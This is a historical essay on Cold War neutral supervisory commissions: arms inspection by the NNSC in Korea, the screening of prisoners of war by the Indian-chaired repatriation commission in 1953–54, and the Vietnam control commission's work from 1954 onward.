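5. Each month, the NNSC's analysts compared the teams' figures with the ones both sides sent in daily, and the heads of the four delegations signed an evaluation.

If the train was declared to carry twelve guns but carried fifteen, a careful count would expose the extra three. But if those three crossed the border at another town, the declaration and the count would both show twelve, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong.

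This is why the signatures made the Swiss uneasy. Fritz Real led their delegation from February to September 1956 and wrote a final report the following January. In *Tätigkeit der schweizerischen Delegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission in Korea, Februar-September 1956*, Real (2023) counts it as a gain that the Swiss no longer had to vouch for compliance by signing the evaluations.

### What the teams saw in the North

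Only Manpo and Sinuiju had any traffic in 1953, and neither had much, according to Jonsson, who cites a history of the Swiss mission by Urs Mueller-Lhotska, a Swiss colonel. The northern side allowed checks only with two hours' notice. It also withheld its original documents from the inspectors, who had to rely on the North Korean authorities' announcements of transports. The team at Manpo checked about four trains a week, and the loads always matched the announcements exactly.

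A perfect record could mean that the northern side was honest, but the inspectors had no independent way to tell. They were checking a train their hosts had prepared against a list their hosts had written. Two hours was also enough time to move something away. Rihner's northern teams had travelled at about 15 kilometres an hour on the damaged lines, and at that speed a train could be 30 kilometres away before the check began.

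Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju in November 1953. He and the whole team, about thirty people including interpreters and liaison officers, went to the railway station and found many boxes of apples. At a second station they found scrap metal. Grafström asked whether the group could cross the bridge over the Yalu River into China as tourists. The hosts refused twice, saying each time that there was a border there. At the commission's 37th meeting, a Swedish delegate said, "In the North, the inspection teams have seen and heard nothing."

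These accounts come from the UNC's nominees, but the Czechoslovaks had similar complaints. According to the Charles University page *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, they wrote in internal reports that North Korea often hampered their work by giving them false information and too little help. They had no obvious reason to invent this, since the reports were not meant for the UNC.

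The Swiss and Swedish members also wanted surprise checks. In May 1954 they complained to the MAC that the "spot checks" in the North were an illusion. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, thought the complaint was too sweeping. In a letter published by Zala and colleagues, he told the head of the delegation that it would have been better to cite specific occasions when the Poles and Czechoslovaks had prevented a surprise check that the Swiss and Swedes had requested. He thought it damning enough that the teams at three of the five northern ports were carrying out no checks at all. The Swiss and Swedes had proposed moving those teams to places with more traffic.

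By then the northern side had also closed its territory to investigations of alleged violations. On 12 February 1954, its senior officer on the MAC wrote that it would not permit inquiries based on "slanderous" UNC accusations. Five days later, the Swedish delegate asked the NNSC whether mobile teams could go north only when North Korea admitted a violation. In their introduction, Zala and colleagues write that North Korea allowed no investigations of the ports after February 1954. They can't mean the routine checks of declared shipments, because Real describes teams still making them in 1956.

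### How inspection shrank in the South

The southern ports were much busier. Rihner reported that some teams there worked on Sundays as well as weekdays, checking the UNC's large troop rotations and its replacement equipment. According to a Swedish military textbook cited by Jonsson, the southern side reported quickly and probably fairly.

But the UNC kept poor records. In November 1953 Grafström called it notoriously careless with its reports on equipment entering and leaving the country, and its liaison officers worked badly with the teams. The Swedes and Swiss therefore found its figures hard to evaluate. Mistakes like these are normal at a busy port, so the perfect match at Manpo looks more like the result of careful preparation than of good bookkeeping.

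The Swedes and Swiss tried to get the same inspection rules on both sides of the line. They could not get the North to meet the stricter southern standard, so the South adopted the northern one. From April 1954 the UNC stopped showing original documents, and teams had to apply before they could inspect a troop rotation.

The Swiss had a part in this. In July 1954 their foreign ministry sent a new adviser a confidential briefing, which Zala and colleagues also publish. In it, the ministry explained that the South had adopted the northern conditions after talks between Paul Wacker, the head of the Swiss delegation, and the American member of the MAC. The ministry noted with some satisfaction that this had more or less restored the balance. Equal treatment mattered greatly to a neutral country, but here it meant the commission learned less about both sides.

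Real describes "massive" restrictions at the southern ports that began in 1954 and 1955 and had almost halted the inspection teams' work by 1956. According to him, they arose because the UNC wanted to avoid any incident between the inspectors and South Koreans, and because it had handed much of the running of the ports to South Korean military and civilian services. Real accepted that the security problem was genuine, but he thought the restrictions could hardly be reconciled with the wording or purpose of the armistice.

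The UNC offered helicopter flights in place of checks on the ground. Real told the commission that the armistice permitted aerial inspections, but that they should be the exception and had to be effective. An inspector in a helicopter might see a ship unloading, but could not open a crate or check whether a gun was the same type as the one it replaced.

By this time the NNSC had cut its fixed teams from ten to six, and the remaining ones had settled into a predictable routine. Real noticed that the Poles and Czechoslovaks in the North insisted on inspecting in person every shipment their hosts announced, while teams in the South often just checked the paperwork for small movements, as the commission's instructions allowed. He suspected that his Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues were collecting evidence that northern inspection was more thorough. He ordered the Swiss officers in the North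 to use the paperwork method too, and after some resistance the Poles and Czechoslovaks agreed.

Real's order made the statistics fairer, and it gave up little information because the northern side had chosen and announced the shipments anyway. But a Swiss delegate was now reducing physical checks in the North, where the Swiss had earlier asked for more.

### The prison camps, August 1953

Mobile teams were supposed to make up for the limits of the fixed ones. The NNSC used only four mobile teams in 1953, three of which went to prison camps in the South, and then reduced the reserve from ten to six.

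The armistice let Red Cross representatives from each side visit the other side's camps during the prisoner exchange. On 20 August the northern side accused the UNC of obstructing North Korean and Chinese representatives at three camps, including the large one on Koje island, and in some cases of physically preventing them from working. The UNC denied this. The northern side demanded an investigation, and three teams left the next day. The UNC soon made its own complaint about events at the same camps, and the teams investigated that too.

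In Rihner's account, published by Zala and colleagues, the Americans organised transport and accommodation very well, and access was not a problem. The teams questioned witnesses for about a week. This was slow because a question to a Chinese witness had to be translated into the other inspectors' languages, then into English for the record, and finally into Chinese. Rihner had picked officers with legal training. He complained that the Poles and Czechoslovaks pursued anything that supported the charges against the Americans and ignored or ruled out anything that weakened those charges.

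Two of the three teams could not agree on a report and sent in separate Polish–Czechoslovak and Swedish–Swiss statements. The commission then argued for days and split the same way:

| Accusation | Polish and Czechoslovak members | Swedish and Swiss members |
|---|---|---|
| By the northern side against the UNC | Fully justified | Rejected, with some points called trivial |
| By the UNC against the northern side | Entirely unjustified | Justified, but minor |

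The MAC received the divided report, took note of it and filed it. Rihner summed up the result of all this work as "Nothing!"

Rihner blamed the Poles and Czechoslovaks, and he may have been right about how they questioned witnesses. But he was a party to the dispute, and the votes alone do not prove his point, because the Swedes and Swiss also decided every question in favour of the side that had nominated them. Their willingness to call the UNC's own complaints minor is some evidence that they were weighing the facts, though it did not change the outcome.

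### Uiju airfield, October 1953

The fourth mobile team went north. Soon after the armistice, the UNC received intelligence that the northern side had brought in crated jet fighters, which were Soviet-built MiGs according to Mueller-Lhotska. If they had arrived after the armistice without being declared, they violated paragraph 13(d). On 12 October the UNC asked the NNSC to send a team to the airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border.

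Under the commission's rules, a mobile team should have been ready to leave within two hours, but this one left two days late. According to Jonsson, the Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how anyone could have transported aircraft in this way, refused to send a team and claimed that a side could turn down a mobile inspection, though the armistice gave it no such right. They also objected that the UNC had written "Communists" in its request instead of the northern armies' official names, and the UNC had to send a corrected version the next day. Rihner thought this objection was a delaying tactic, but he admitted that the American letter was careless and had made the objection easy.

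The team, chaired by a Swiss officer, inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area. It found no crates, but there were fighters at the base. Any that had been there during the war were legal, while any that had arrived since probably were not. The Swiss member asked the base commander for the flight log, which might have shown when the fighters arrived, but the commander refused at once.

The Czechoslovaks then proposed a joint report stating that the fighters had been at Uiju during the war, but the Swedes and Swiss would not sign it. The team's members had agreed on some of what they saw, but after long arguments the NNSC could not produce a joint report for the MAC. Rihner attached to his own report a copy of a common text followed by two different evaluations.

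Any crates could have been disposed of well before the two-day delay, although two days was also enough time to burn them. The UNC made its request eleven weeks after the armistice, and the intelligence had arrived near the start of that period. Anyone who had unpacked aircraft at Uiju in August had no reason to keep the crates until October. The failure to find them is therefore weak evidence that the UNC was wrong. The refusal to show the log suggests that the UNC was right but does not prove it, since a commander might also refuse to show an enemy's nominees a record of military flights for ordinary reasons of secrecy.

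### Membership and access

The American scholar Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, dismissed the NNSC as neither neutral nor supervisory. In his view, it was not neutral because two communist states had half the votes, and not supervisory because North Korea could block access to anything important. A designer would have to fix these problems separately, because new members would still lack access, and access alone would not make a divided commission agree.

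One way to separate them is to ask what would have happened if all four inspectors had been as independent as the Swiss wanted to be, with everything else unchanged.

| What went wrong | Immediate cause | Would independent inspectors have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idle ports in the North | Armistice fixed the posts | No |
| Checks that could only confirm declarations | Notice and document rules | No |
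| Few or no surprise checks in the North | Polish and Czechoslovak opposition, and the notice rule | Only if the northern side had let them in |
| Late departure for Uiju | Polish and Czechoslovak objections | Mostly |
| No flight log at Uiju | Base commander's refusal | No |
| No agreed finding on Uiju | Split commission | They might have agreed that the evidence was inconclusive |
| No agreed finding on the prison camps | Split commission | Probably |
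| Frozen inspection in the South | UNC and South Korean restrictions | Partly |

The prison camps are the clearest case of inspections failing because of the mix of members, since the inspectors got in, heard the witnesses and still could not agree. At the ports, limited access was a bigger problem than membership, because even a team of four Swiss officers at Manpo would have met the same trains with the same two hours' notice.

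The Swiss reached a similar view at the time, although they had good reason to be annoyed with their Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues. In a July 1954 briefing, the foreign ministry blamed the commission's weakness on the armistice itself, which opened few places to regular checks and gave the commission an even number of members, so it could not act when they disagreed. In practice, the ministry wrote, the NNSC could check only what the parties wanted it to check. Wacker told a parliamentary committee in September that the system depended on each side keeping its promise to send everything through the five ports.

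Rihner pointed out that the commission was watching ten places on several thousand kilometres of coast and border, and that its inspectors could not leave the areas marked out for them. Either side could land cargo on an open beach or fly aircraft into an airfield that had no inspection team. Grafström estimated that effective control would need "at least one hundred or so inspection sites" on each side, rather than the existing five.

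Inspecting two hundred sites would have required a much larger organisation. With four officers at each site, the commission would have needed 800 officers, compared with 40 at the original ten ports. At the lower end of Rihner's figures, each port had 22 people from the four delegations, so two hundred sites would have needed 4,400. The delegations had about 770 people in 1953. The extra posts would have closed gaps in the border, but they would not have changed what inspectors could do at each one. If the northern side had kept its notice rule, inspectors at the hundred sites there would still have been limited to comparing trains with lists.

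The two kinds of failure also affected each other, especially in the South. The South Korean government did not regard the NNSC as neutral. Around New Year 1955, the South Korean chief of police urged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave "peacefully", because he could not guarantee their safety. The security measures that Real complained about were meant to prevent clashes with South Koreans, so the presence of two communist delegations helped close the southern ports to the Swedes and Swiss as well. This is why the table gives "partly" for the South.

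Friendly inspectors did not make the North more open. China helped direct the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations, but the Czechoslovaks still complained of false information. A host may keep secrets even from friendly inspectors, particularly when they travel with two officers nominated by the enemy.

### The UNC's case against the teams

The UNC put nearly all the blame on the northern side and its nominees. In February 1956 its senior officer on the MAC said that evidence from more than 29 months showed that the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations had deliberately destroyed the value of the inspection teams. General Robert Gard repeated the charge on 31 May, when he announced that the UNC was suspending inspection in the South. He added that the UNC had faithfully observed the armistice and cooperated fully with the teams on its own territory.

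He also had figures showing that, over the period the UNC cited, the northern side had submitted 162 reports on combat material and the UNC 1,969, about twelve times as many. The northern reports did not mention aircraft.

These numbers are not conclusive, because they count each side's own declarations rather than what inspectors found, and one report could cover a few rifles or a trainload of guns. The northern side might have filed fewer because it was smuggling, because it was importing less or because it put more into each report. The absence of aircraft from its reports is harder to explain innocently. An air force that flies jets for nearly three years will normally lose or wear out a few, and the fighters at Uiju show that the northern side had some. James Lee, a former adviser to the UNC on the MAC, later wrote that there was strong evidence that North Korea had brought in aircraft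 and weapons away from the ports. Yet when American officials considered dropping paragraph 13(d), they found it easier to agree that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile than to prove that the northern side had broken the armistice.

Real's account is a useful check on the UNC's because his country owed its seat to the UNC. Gard's abrupt end to the inspections irritated him, which may have made his tone harsher. But the Swiss government had wanted to be rid of the fixed teams for some time, so he had little reason to exaggerate how badly the UNC had treated them.

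His evidence contradicts Gard's claim of full cooperation. Gard did not mention the restrictions in the South, which were serious and long-standing. Real was preparing to raise them with the UNC when the suspension made this pointless. The Poles and Czechoslovaks had hardly ever tried to exploit the contrast with the North, and Real supposed they kept quiet to preserve the commission at any cost. He also noted that the UNC's accusations against them overwhelmingly concerned events between 1953 and the summer of 1955.

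None of this clears the northern side. Real did not claim that the teams in the North could have detected smuggling, and the earlier Swiss and Swedish reports are strong evidence that they could not. Although the UNC was largely right about the North, it was wrong about its own conduct. Real doubted that the NNSC had enough evidence to reach a verdict on the UNC's most important charge, that the northern side had been illegally rearming.

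## Screening prisoners of war in Korea, 1953–1954

India served on the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission (NNRC) with the four states of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) and could break ties between them. Indian soldiers guarded the prisoners of war who had not asked to go home. The NNRC was supposed to make sure these men had a free choice, but after more than five months its members still disagreed about whether the choice had been free.

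### The dispute over return

The 1949 Geneva Convention requires captors to send prisoners of war home without delay once the fighting ends, and the northern side took this to mean all of them. The United Nations Command (UNC) held thousands of Chinese and North Korean soldiers who were afraid to return and said they would resist, and it refused to send anyone back by force. But a prisoner's stated choice was hard to trust, because his captors ran the camp and had a political interest in his answer.

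In December 1952 the UN General Assembly voted 54 to 5 for a compromise. United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* describes the resolution, which proposed a repatriation commission of four states that had not fought, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. The northern side rejected this plan but agreed to a five-nation version in June 1953. In its account, published by the United Nations (1954), the UN Command stressed that the agreement ruled out both forced return and indefinite captivity. The northern side put more weight on a clause promising every prisoner the opportunity to exercise his right to go home.

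### From custody to choice

The procedure had five steps:

1. Each command handed its remaining prisoners to Indian troops in the Demilitarised Zone.
2. For ninety days, officers from a prisoner's own side could tell him about his rights and his freedom to return. The agreement called these talks "explanations". Representatives of the five member states attended, and the other command could send observers.
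3. A prisoner who wanted to go home applied to the commission, which voted on his application.
4. After ninety days, the cases of those who remained went to the political conference recommended in the armistice.
5. After 120 days, anyone whose future the conference had not settled became a civilian.

The Indian chairman, Lieutenant-General K. S. Thimayya, was also responsible for carrying out the commission's decisions. Major-General S. P. P. Thorat commanded the guards. India sent about 6,000 troops, but according to the United Nations' *Reports of the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission* (1954), they never included more than 2,818 riflemen. The southern camp alone held eight times as many prisoners as there were riflemen, in 55 compounds.

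| | Southern camp | Northern camp |
|---|---|---|
| Former captor | UNC | Northern side |
| Prisoners received, September 1953 | 22,604 | 359 |
| Heard explanations by 23 December | 3,190 | 255 |
| Chose return after explanations | 137 | 0 |
| Returned without explanations by 23 December | 232 | 8 |
| Left Indian custody in January 1954 | 21,805 handed back to the UNC | 347 went north with the Red Cross |

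The southern camp held 14,704 Chinese and 7,900 North Koreans, and the northern camp held 335 South Koreans, 23 Americans and one Briton. The January figures exclude the smaller groups who escaped, died, went home later or asked to go to a neutral country.

### Who controlled the compounds

The prisoners in the southern camp arrived already organised, and the leaders who spoke for each compound opposed return. All five members of the commission agreed that a man who wanted to go home often had to apply secretly and in fear for his life. On 1 November prisoners beat two men in front of the commission's representatives for asking to go home. The Indians investigated nine suspected murders.

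They also intercepted letters between compounds. The letters pointed to a headquarters in Seoul under the South Korean army's provost marshal, its chief of military police, with the American field hospital in the camp as the main link. This is good evidence that outsiders were directing the organisation, though the commission could not establish how it had begun.

On 20 September the Czechoslovak member proposed breaking up the organisation and separating its leaders from the other prisoners. The Swedes and Swiss objected that the Geneva Convention let prisoners organise themselves and did not allow segregating them for their politics. India sympathised with the Czechoslovak proposal but thought it impractical. Thorat had only 1,524 riflemen that day, and the organisation's cells were so small that they would probably have survived any reshuffling of the prisoners. The proposal failed, and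 the leaders stayed in charge.

### The decision not to use force

Explanations began on 15 October, three weeks late. Both commands had objected to the sites built for them, and the UNC needed until mid-October to build a larger one in the south. The Korean War Educator, a history website, describes a rush to finish 32 explanation points by midnight on 13 October.

On 16 October the northern side asked to see 1,000 North Koreans, who refused to leave their compounds. Thorat was ready to clear the tents one by one, but the prisoners in the surrounding compounds grew more threatening, and he estimated that clearing the tents would cause 300 or 400 casualties. He asked the commission for a clear order.

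The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted Thimayya to go ahead with the operation. The Swedish and Swiss members opposed force except to keep discipline, and the Swiss member warned that his government might leave the commission. India agreed with the Poles and Czechoslovaks that the terms allowed force, so the commission could have authorised the operation by three votes to two. But Indian soldiers would have had to do the shooting, and Thimayya wanted all five governments to share responsibility for the deaths. Without unanimous support, he called the operation off.

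His decision not to use force is hard to fault, because force could have killed hundreds of the prisoners whose freedom of choice it was meant to protect. But the decision let the compound leaders block the explanations. The Indians then had to persuade the leaders to let their men attend, and the Poles and Czechoslovaks refused to take part in those talks.

The northern side then made the problem worse by slowing down. On 15 October its officers saw about 182 prisoners an hour in 32 tents, or about ten minutes each. By 5 November they were seeing 23 an hour, or more than eighty minutes each if every tent was in use, and some sessions lasted up to five hours. They could no longer finish a compound in a day. The commission's rules required the guards to separate men who had heard explanations from those who had not, but the Indians had no spare compound. When Thimayya offered to build one,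 the prisoners' leaders refused to let their men come out if the guards were going to separate them.

The northern side insisted on the rule and would not accept a whole compound each day instead. As a result, explanations in the southern camp were held on only ten of the ninety days. The northern side blamed the UNC's agents and the commission's timidity. The Swedes and Swiss replied that the northern side could have held explanations every day after 15 October by taking the prisoners who were willing to attend. The rule supported the northern side, but it lost most of its chances to reach prisoners through its own tactics.

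The UNC did not start explanations in the northern camp until 2 December. The explanations stopped on 11 December, when South Korean prisoners insisted on questioning the explainers and refused to leave the tents.

### What the choices reveal

About 4 per cent of the southern prisoners who heard explanations chose to go home. The UNC cited this figure as proof that the rest had chosen freely. But the way these men chose suggests that the explanations did little to persuade anyone.

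Most prisoners walked to the tents quietly and began shouting the same slogans once inside. Of those who chose to return, all but two said so as soon as they entered. They had apparently decided already and had been waiting for a safe moment to speak. One of the two hesitated for so long that Thimayya had him taken away to think. Left alone, the man decided to go home, and he told the commission that he had always wanted to but could not overcome his fears.

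The results also varied a good deal from one compound to another:

| Compound, all Chinese | Date | Heard explanations | Chose return |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.31 | 15 October | 491 | 10 (2%) |
| B.3 | 21–22 December | 432 | 56 (13%) |
| B.4 | 23 December | 250 | 11 (4%) |

The men of B.3 were the first to be kept apart from the others after attending. This may have made it easier for them to choose to go home, but a much smaller share of the men in B.4 did so under the same arrangement. Longer sessions don't explain the difference either, since only four of the 341 men seen on 4 and 5 November, when sessions were slow, chose to go home.

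The best evidence of fear among the prisoners came by accident, when the Indians checked names on 31 December in enclosure B, which held roughly 4,400 Chinese. They brought in more guards than usual and took the men out of their tents one at a time. A broadcast had told the prisoners that they could still go home, although their leaders had apparently said it was too late. During the check 135 men asked to return and 131 did, almost as many as had returned through ten days of explanations.

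Even so, most of the prisoners may genuinely have wanted to avoid going home. If everyone in the southern camp had chosen return at B.3's rate, about 2,900 would have gone home and nearly 20,000 would not. This estimate is rough, because fear may also have affected the men of B.3, and they may not have been typical. But it suggests that coercion could have kept a couple of thousand men from going home even if the UNC was right about the majority.

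### Majority and minority reports

India, Poland and Czechoslovakia adopted the commission's interim report on 24 December. Sweden and Switzerland abstained and wrote their own report. The commission split the same way over the final report in February, to which the Swedish and Swiss members added dissenting conclusions.

The majority found that no prisoner in the southern camp had been free to seek repatriation while inside his compound. They could not certify that even the men who heard explanations were free from threats. In the final report they wrote that calling the prisoners' refusal voluntary would be "a bare assertion unsupported by any evidence". They had conceded in December that they could not say how many men fear had kept from seeking repatriation.

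The Swedes and Swiss accepted that the organisations were strong and had committed murders, but argued that prisoners had had chances to leave, pointing out that 726 had gone home or asked to go to a neutral country. Those cases prove that determined men could leave, but they don't show how many others were too frightened to try.

The dissenters were more convincing about the northern camp. The Swedes and Swiss concluded that an organisation as strong as the southern one was controlling the prisoners there, though the majority had found no evidence of one. The prisoners all behaved in the same way, made the same demands and stopped attending explanations at the same time, and none of the 255 who heard explanations chose to return. The eight who did go back had escaped from their compound, although the majority thought this had been fairly easy.

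Coverage on both sides of the Cold War made the result sound simpler than it was. In *Commission says U.S. wrecked POW talks*, a newspaper report from Panmunjom, Alan Winnington wrote that the commission's majority had put the guilt squarely on the United States, though the majority had named South Korean interference and spread the blame for the delays more widely. A British newsreel, *Anti-Reds Return* (1954), called the prisoners' release "a happy ending".

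### Why Thimayya handed the prisoners back

The ninety days for explanations ended on 23 December. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted explanations to continue until the northern side had received its full ninety days. India also thought an extension was desirable, but it voted with Sweden and Switzerland that it required both commands' agreement, and the UNC refused. The political conference that was supposed to consider the remaining prisoners had never met.

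The next deadline was 23 January, when the UNC expected the commission to declare the prisoners civilians. Sweden proposed doing so, but this time India voted with Poland and Czechoslovakia to reject it. India believed the commission could not release men who had not been through explanations and whose cases no conference had considered. It also believed that its authority to hold them was about to expire.

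| Question | Poland and Czechoslovakia | Sweden and Switzerland | India | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use force despite heavy casualties? | Yes | No | Only if all agreed | No force |
| Continue explanations after 23 December? | Yes | No | Only if both commands agreed | Explanations ended |
| Declare the prisoners civilians? | No | Yes | No | No declaration |
| Return them to their former captors? | No | Yes, on practical grounds | Yes | Thimayya returned them |

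On 14 January Thimayya told both commands that he would return the prisoners before the deadline. He asked them not to change the prisoners' status until explanations and the conference had taken place, and said he wanted to avoid violence. The UNC rejected these conditions but prepared to receive the men. Between the morning of 20 January and the early hours of the 21st, the Indians handed over 21,805 prisoners. Another 92 asked to go home during the transfer.

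The commission then resolved, over Swedish and Swiss opposition, that releasing the prisoners would break the agreement. The UNC released them on 23 January anyway. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council that this was one of the free world's greatest psychological victories over communism, according to the Office of the Historian. The northern side refused to formally take back the prisoners it had captured, so the Indian guards withdrew and Red Cross representatives led 347 of them north on 28 January. In March, the Indian government told the Parliament of India (1954) that another 88 prisoners from the two camps had gone to India while it looked for countries to take them.

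Thimayya knew the UNC intended to release the prisoners, so returning them favoured the UNC in practice. But keeping them would have required a few thousand Indian soldiers, on the UNC's side of the line, to guard some 22,000 men whom the UNC considered free. He avoided a confrontation with the UNC by returning them, but he did not declare the commission's work complete, and so refused to certify the prisoners' choice, which the commission had been unable to test.

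### What the vote and the guards added

India's vote let the commission make decisions that the NNSC could not have made. The commission ended explanations, refused to declare the prisoners civilians and published a finding that one side disliked. India sided with different pairs of members on different questions, so neither bloc could rely on its vote. The vote was less useful when a decision might lead to deaths, because India also had to carry out the decision.

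The Indian guards probably added more. They lived beside the prisoners, read intercepted letters and could call an unexpected headcount, whereas the NNSC's inspectors at Manpo saw only announced trains. The guards could enter a compound without the UNC's permission, but they needed enough soldiers to do it safely.

But India had custody of the prisoners without any power over the two commands, and it still depended on both to hold murder trials. Seven Chinese prisoners accused of killing a man who wanted to go home chose American defence lawyers supplied by the UNC. The northern side objected and withheld the prosecution's witnesses, who had since returned to it, so the court could not sit. A second trial, of three Koreans, opened on 6 January with witnesses still in Indian custody. After the handover the UNC treated the defence witnesses as free civilians and would not produce them, and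 the defence lawyers stopped attending. On 18 February Thimayya gave the UNC all seventeen murder suspects and their case files, and three days later the commission dissolved.

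## What the commission found in Vietnam, 1954–1973

The Vietnam commission opened its headquarters in Hanoi on 11 August 1954. Its first job was simpler than Thimayya's, because both armies wanted to make the moves it was supervising. Within a few years it was reporting on two governments that were preparing to fight each other and didn't want inspectors looking closely.

### Separating the armies

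Jasica (1966), in *Den internasjonale kontrollkommisjonen i Vietnam*, counts 126,000 French Union troops moving south and 130,000 people going north, of whom 87,000 were soldiers and the rest administrators, freed prisoners and their families. Jasica, a Polish lawyer who had served in his country's delegation for almost four years, writes that both movements finished on time and that the commission had to step in only a few times.

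The handover of Hanoi was harder, because the French thought they could decide which public installations to take with them. The commission formed a committee of Indian, Canadian and Polish technicians to help settle the disputes. After a week of joint administration, the city changed hands in two days. The final transfer of Haiphong took eight hours. Brosnan also considers these two evacuations the commission's most valuable work.

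France wanted to leave and the Viet Minh wanted the territory, so each had a reason to keep to the timetable. Schreiber argues in *The Road to Hell* that the commission's only task was to ease the French out, not to keep the peace. The agreement gave the commission many other duties, but the French withdrawal was the only one for which both parties needed its help.

### Who could leave the North

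Under Article 14(d), civilians could move to the other zone while the armies were regrouping, and the authorities had to help them. Most governments expected no more than several tens of thousands to go. *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam* (Słowiak, 2019) cites commission documents that record 892,876 people moving south and 4,269 moving north. The real totals are uncertain because many people travelled without registering and a few crossed repeatedly to collect more refugee aid.

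Both sides campaigned hard to influence whether northerners moved south. Ngo Dinh Diem, the South's Catholic prime minister and later its president, wanted northern Catholics, his main supporters, to come. With American help, his side spread rumours that the United States would bomb the North, and priests told villagers that the Virgin Mary had already left. Northern officials replied that the Americans would eat the refugees or drown them at sea. Few southerners went north, in Jasica's view because they expected the elections due in 1956 to give the Viet Minh the whole country anyway.

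Most complaints about freedom of movement concerned northern officials who refused travel permits or kept people away from the offices that issued them. The commission sent 34 mobile teams to investigate. At Phat Diem, nearly 10,000 people had gathered around the cathedral by early October 1954. After a team intervened, the authorities took 8,268 of them by motor boat to the French evacuation zone.

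Another team arrived in late November to find out whether anyone else wanted to leave. It toured four communes in four days, and 511 people came forward. In a reassuring report, the team described helpful officials and an orderly permit system, and said it could generally go where it liked.

The Canadian member added an appendix that gave a very different account of the visit. Local officials had walked ahead of the team and on both sides of it, turning people back before they could speak. One woman had reached the inspectors by wading chest-deep across a canal. The same few people, including a young man who changed his clothes between demonstrations, kept appearing in hostile crowds. At the cathedral, armed guards pushed a nun back into a building when she tried to approach. The team had never seen anyone obtain a permit.

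The Canadian wrote that these things usually happened too fast for him to alert the Indian chairman. He might have exaggerated, since Canada was especially concerned about Christians in the North. But Słowiak found supporting evidence in Polish archives. A Polish delegate reported to Warsaw that his delegation had worked to blame local officials for the permit problems at Phat Diem, to protect the government in Hanoi. The Indians accepted this explanation, and the commission's final report gave the North only a mild reminder of its duties.

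Polish delegates also helped the North by stalling. When the French asked the commission to protect 4,000 of their former irregulars from a northern attack, the Poles raised one doubt after another about the facts and the law. They told Warsaw that this gave their friends a chance to "liquidate the band". In another case, the northern authorities themselves delayed a team bound for the fishing town of Ba Lang. Their liaison officer held it up until 3 January 1955, and armed guards then kept it in the provincial capital, 40 kilometres from the town, until 8 January. By then, troops had put down the resistance in Ba Lang and arrested more than 200 people. The commission criticised the authorities, but the Polish member got it to put some of the blame on a French ship offshore.

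In its third report, the commission called conditions in the North unsatisfactory, and both sides agreed to extend the deadline from May to 20 July 1955. Jasica thinks the commission was wrong about the North, because only 4,749 people went south in the extra time. That figure is weak evidence, because by then the French had left Haiphong, their last port in the North, and anyone still waiting had to leave through territory that northern officials controlled.

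Even so, the inspectors helped a great many people. Neither government wanted bad publicity in these first years, and Słowiak found that officials often let people go simply because a team was present.

### After the French left

The last French troops left Vietnam in April 1956. The commission held that the agreement still bound the South, but Diem's government, which had not signed it, disagreed. According to Jasica, the government told the commission that inspectors could stay in the South purely because of its "love of peace". Diem also refused to hold the elections that were supposed to reunite the country in July 1956. The elections would have ended the commission's work, and without them it was supervising a temporary arrangement with no end date.

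The South had been hard to inspect even before this. Article 14(c) barred reprisals against people for what they had done in the war, and former Viet Minh supporters accused Diem's police of arresting and killing them. Jasica estimates that the commission received 5,000 complaints under this article. The authorities would not produce witnesses or promise to protect them, so the commission could not investigate most of the complaints. On 17 November 1956 the South announced that it would stop answering them. All three members of the commission rejected this position, but the South ignored them.

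The commission had similar trouble inspecting arms. It wanted to send teams out on thirty minutes' notice, but southern liaison officers demanded a day or more. They also kept inspectors off ships and aircraft, and sometimes confined a team to its quarters, saying the police could not protect it. Inspectors could still count some arrivals, and by 1958 they had recorded 2,002 American military personnel entering the South and 1,243 leaving. The commission asked the South to send the other 759 home. A separate American mission, sent to recover equipment left from the war, stayed for more than three years despite the commission's protests and then became part of the permanent American advisory group.

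By Jasica's account, the North gave the teams more freedom, though he admits that it restricted them too. In April 1962, according to the Office of the Historian, the commission wrote to both governments' liaison offices to protest that they were not cooperating with its attempts to inspect for war material.

### Counting the findings

Jasica took these figures from the commission's published reports:

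| Breach | Party blamed | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprisals, Article 14(c) | South | 49 | July 1954–January 1959 |
| Troop arrivals, Article 16 | South | 58 | 1954–1960 |
| Arms imports, Article 17 | South | 70 | 1954–1960 |
| Civilian movement, Article 14(d) | North | 2 | 1954–1955 |
| Failure to help teams, Article 35 | North | 5 | 1954–1955 |

That makes 177 breaches by the South and seven by the North. Jasica's account of them is partisan. In his discussion of arms imports, he writes that the commission never recorded a northern breach of the agreement, but four pages later he lists these seven. He also counts the North's failures to help the teams but gives no matching figure for the South, which obstructed the teams far more often.

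The gap is still too large to dismiss as one delegate's bias. It arose partly because the South's breaches were easier to see. American soldiers and equipment arrived by ship and plane at Saigon, where the commission had a permanent team. Northern fighters and weapons could travel through Laos, where the Vietnam commission had no team to count them.

Ramesh Thakur (1980), in *Peacekeeping and foreign policy*, compared the three delegations' votes more carefully. He went through the commission's published reports and counted each finding on a complaint and each disputed decision about whether to investigate one. If the commission reported several violations at once, he counted them separately. But if a party refused to let it investigate a batch of complaints, he counted one decision against that party. He warns that this could distort the totals, as could private discussions left out of the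 reports.

Suppose the South refuses to let teams investigate forty complaints, while the North admits teams for five and is found guilty each time. The count would be one against the South and five against the North, so a government could improve its record by keeping inspectors out. The South's total in Jasica's table is high despite this, and would presumably have been higher if it had let the teams investigate.

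In July 1962 a British MP also asked the government to publish how many times each side had broken the agreement or failed to cooperate. Edward Heath, answering for the Foreign Office, refused and said copies of the reports were freely available.

### The Special Report of June 1962

From 1959 the South complained more and more often that the North was behind the growing insurgency. According to Jasica, it made about 200 such complaints between 1960 and 1962, most of which described guerrilla attacks but offered no evidence that the North was responsible. The commission could not agree on what to do with the others, so it sent them to its Legal Committee, made up of advisers from the three delegations under an Indian chairman.

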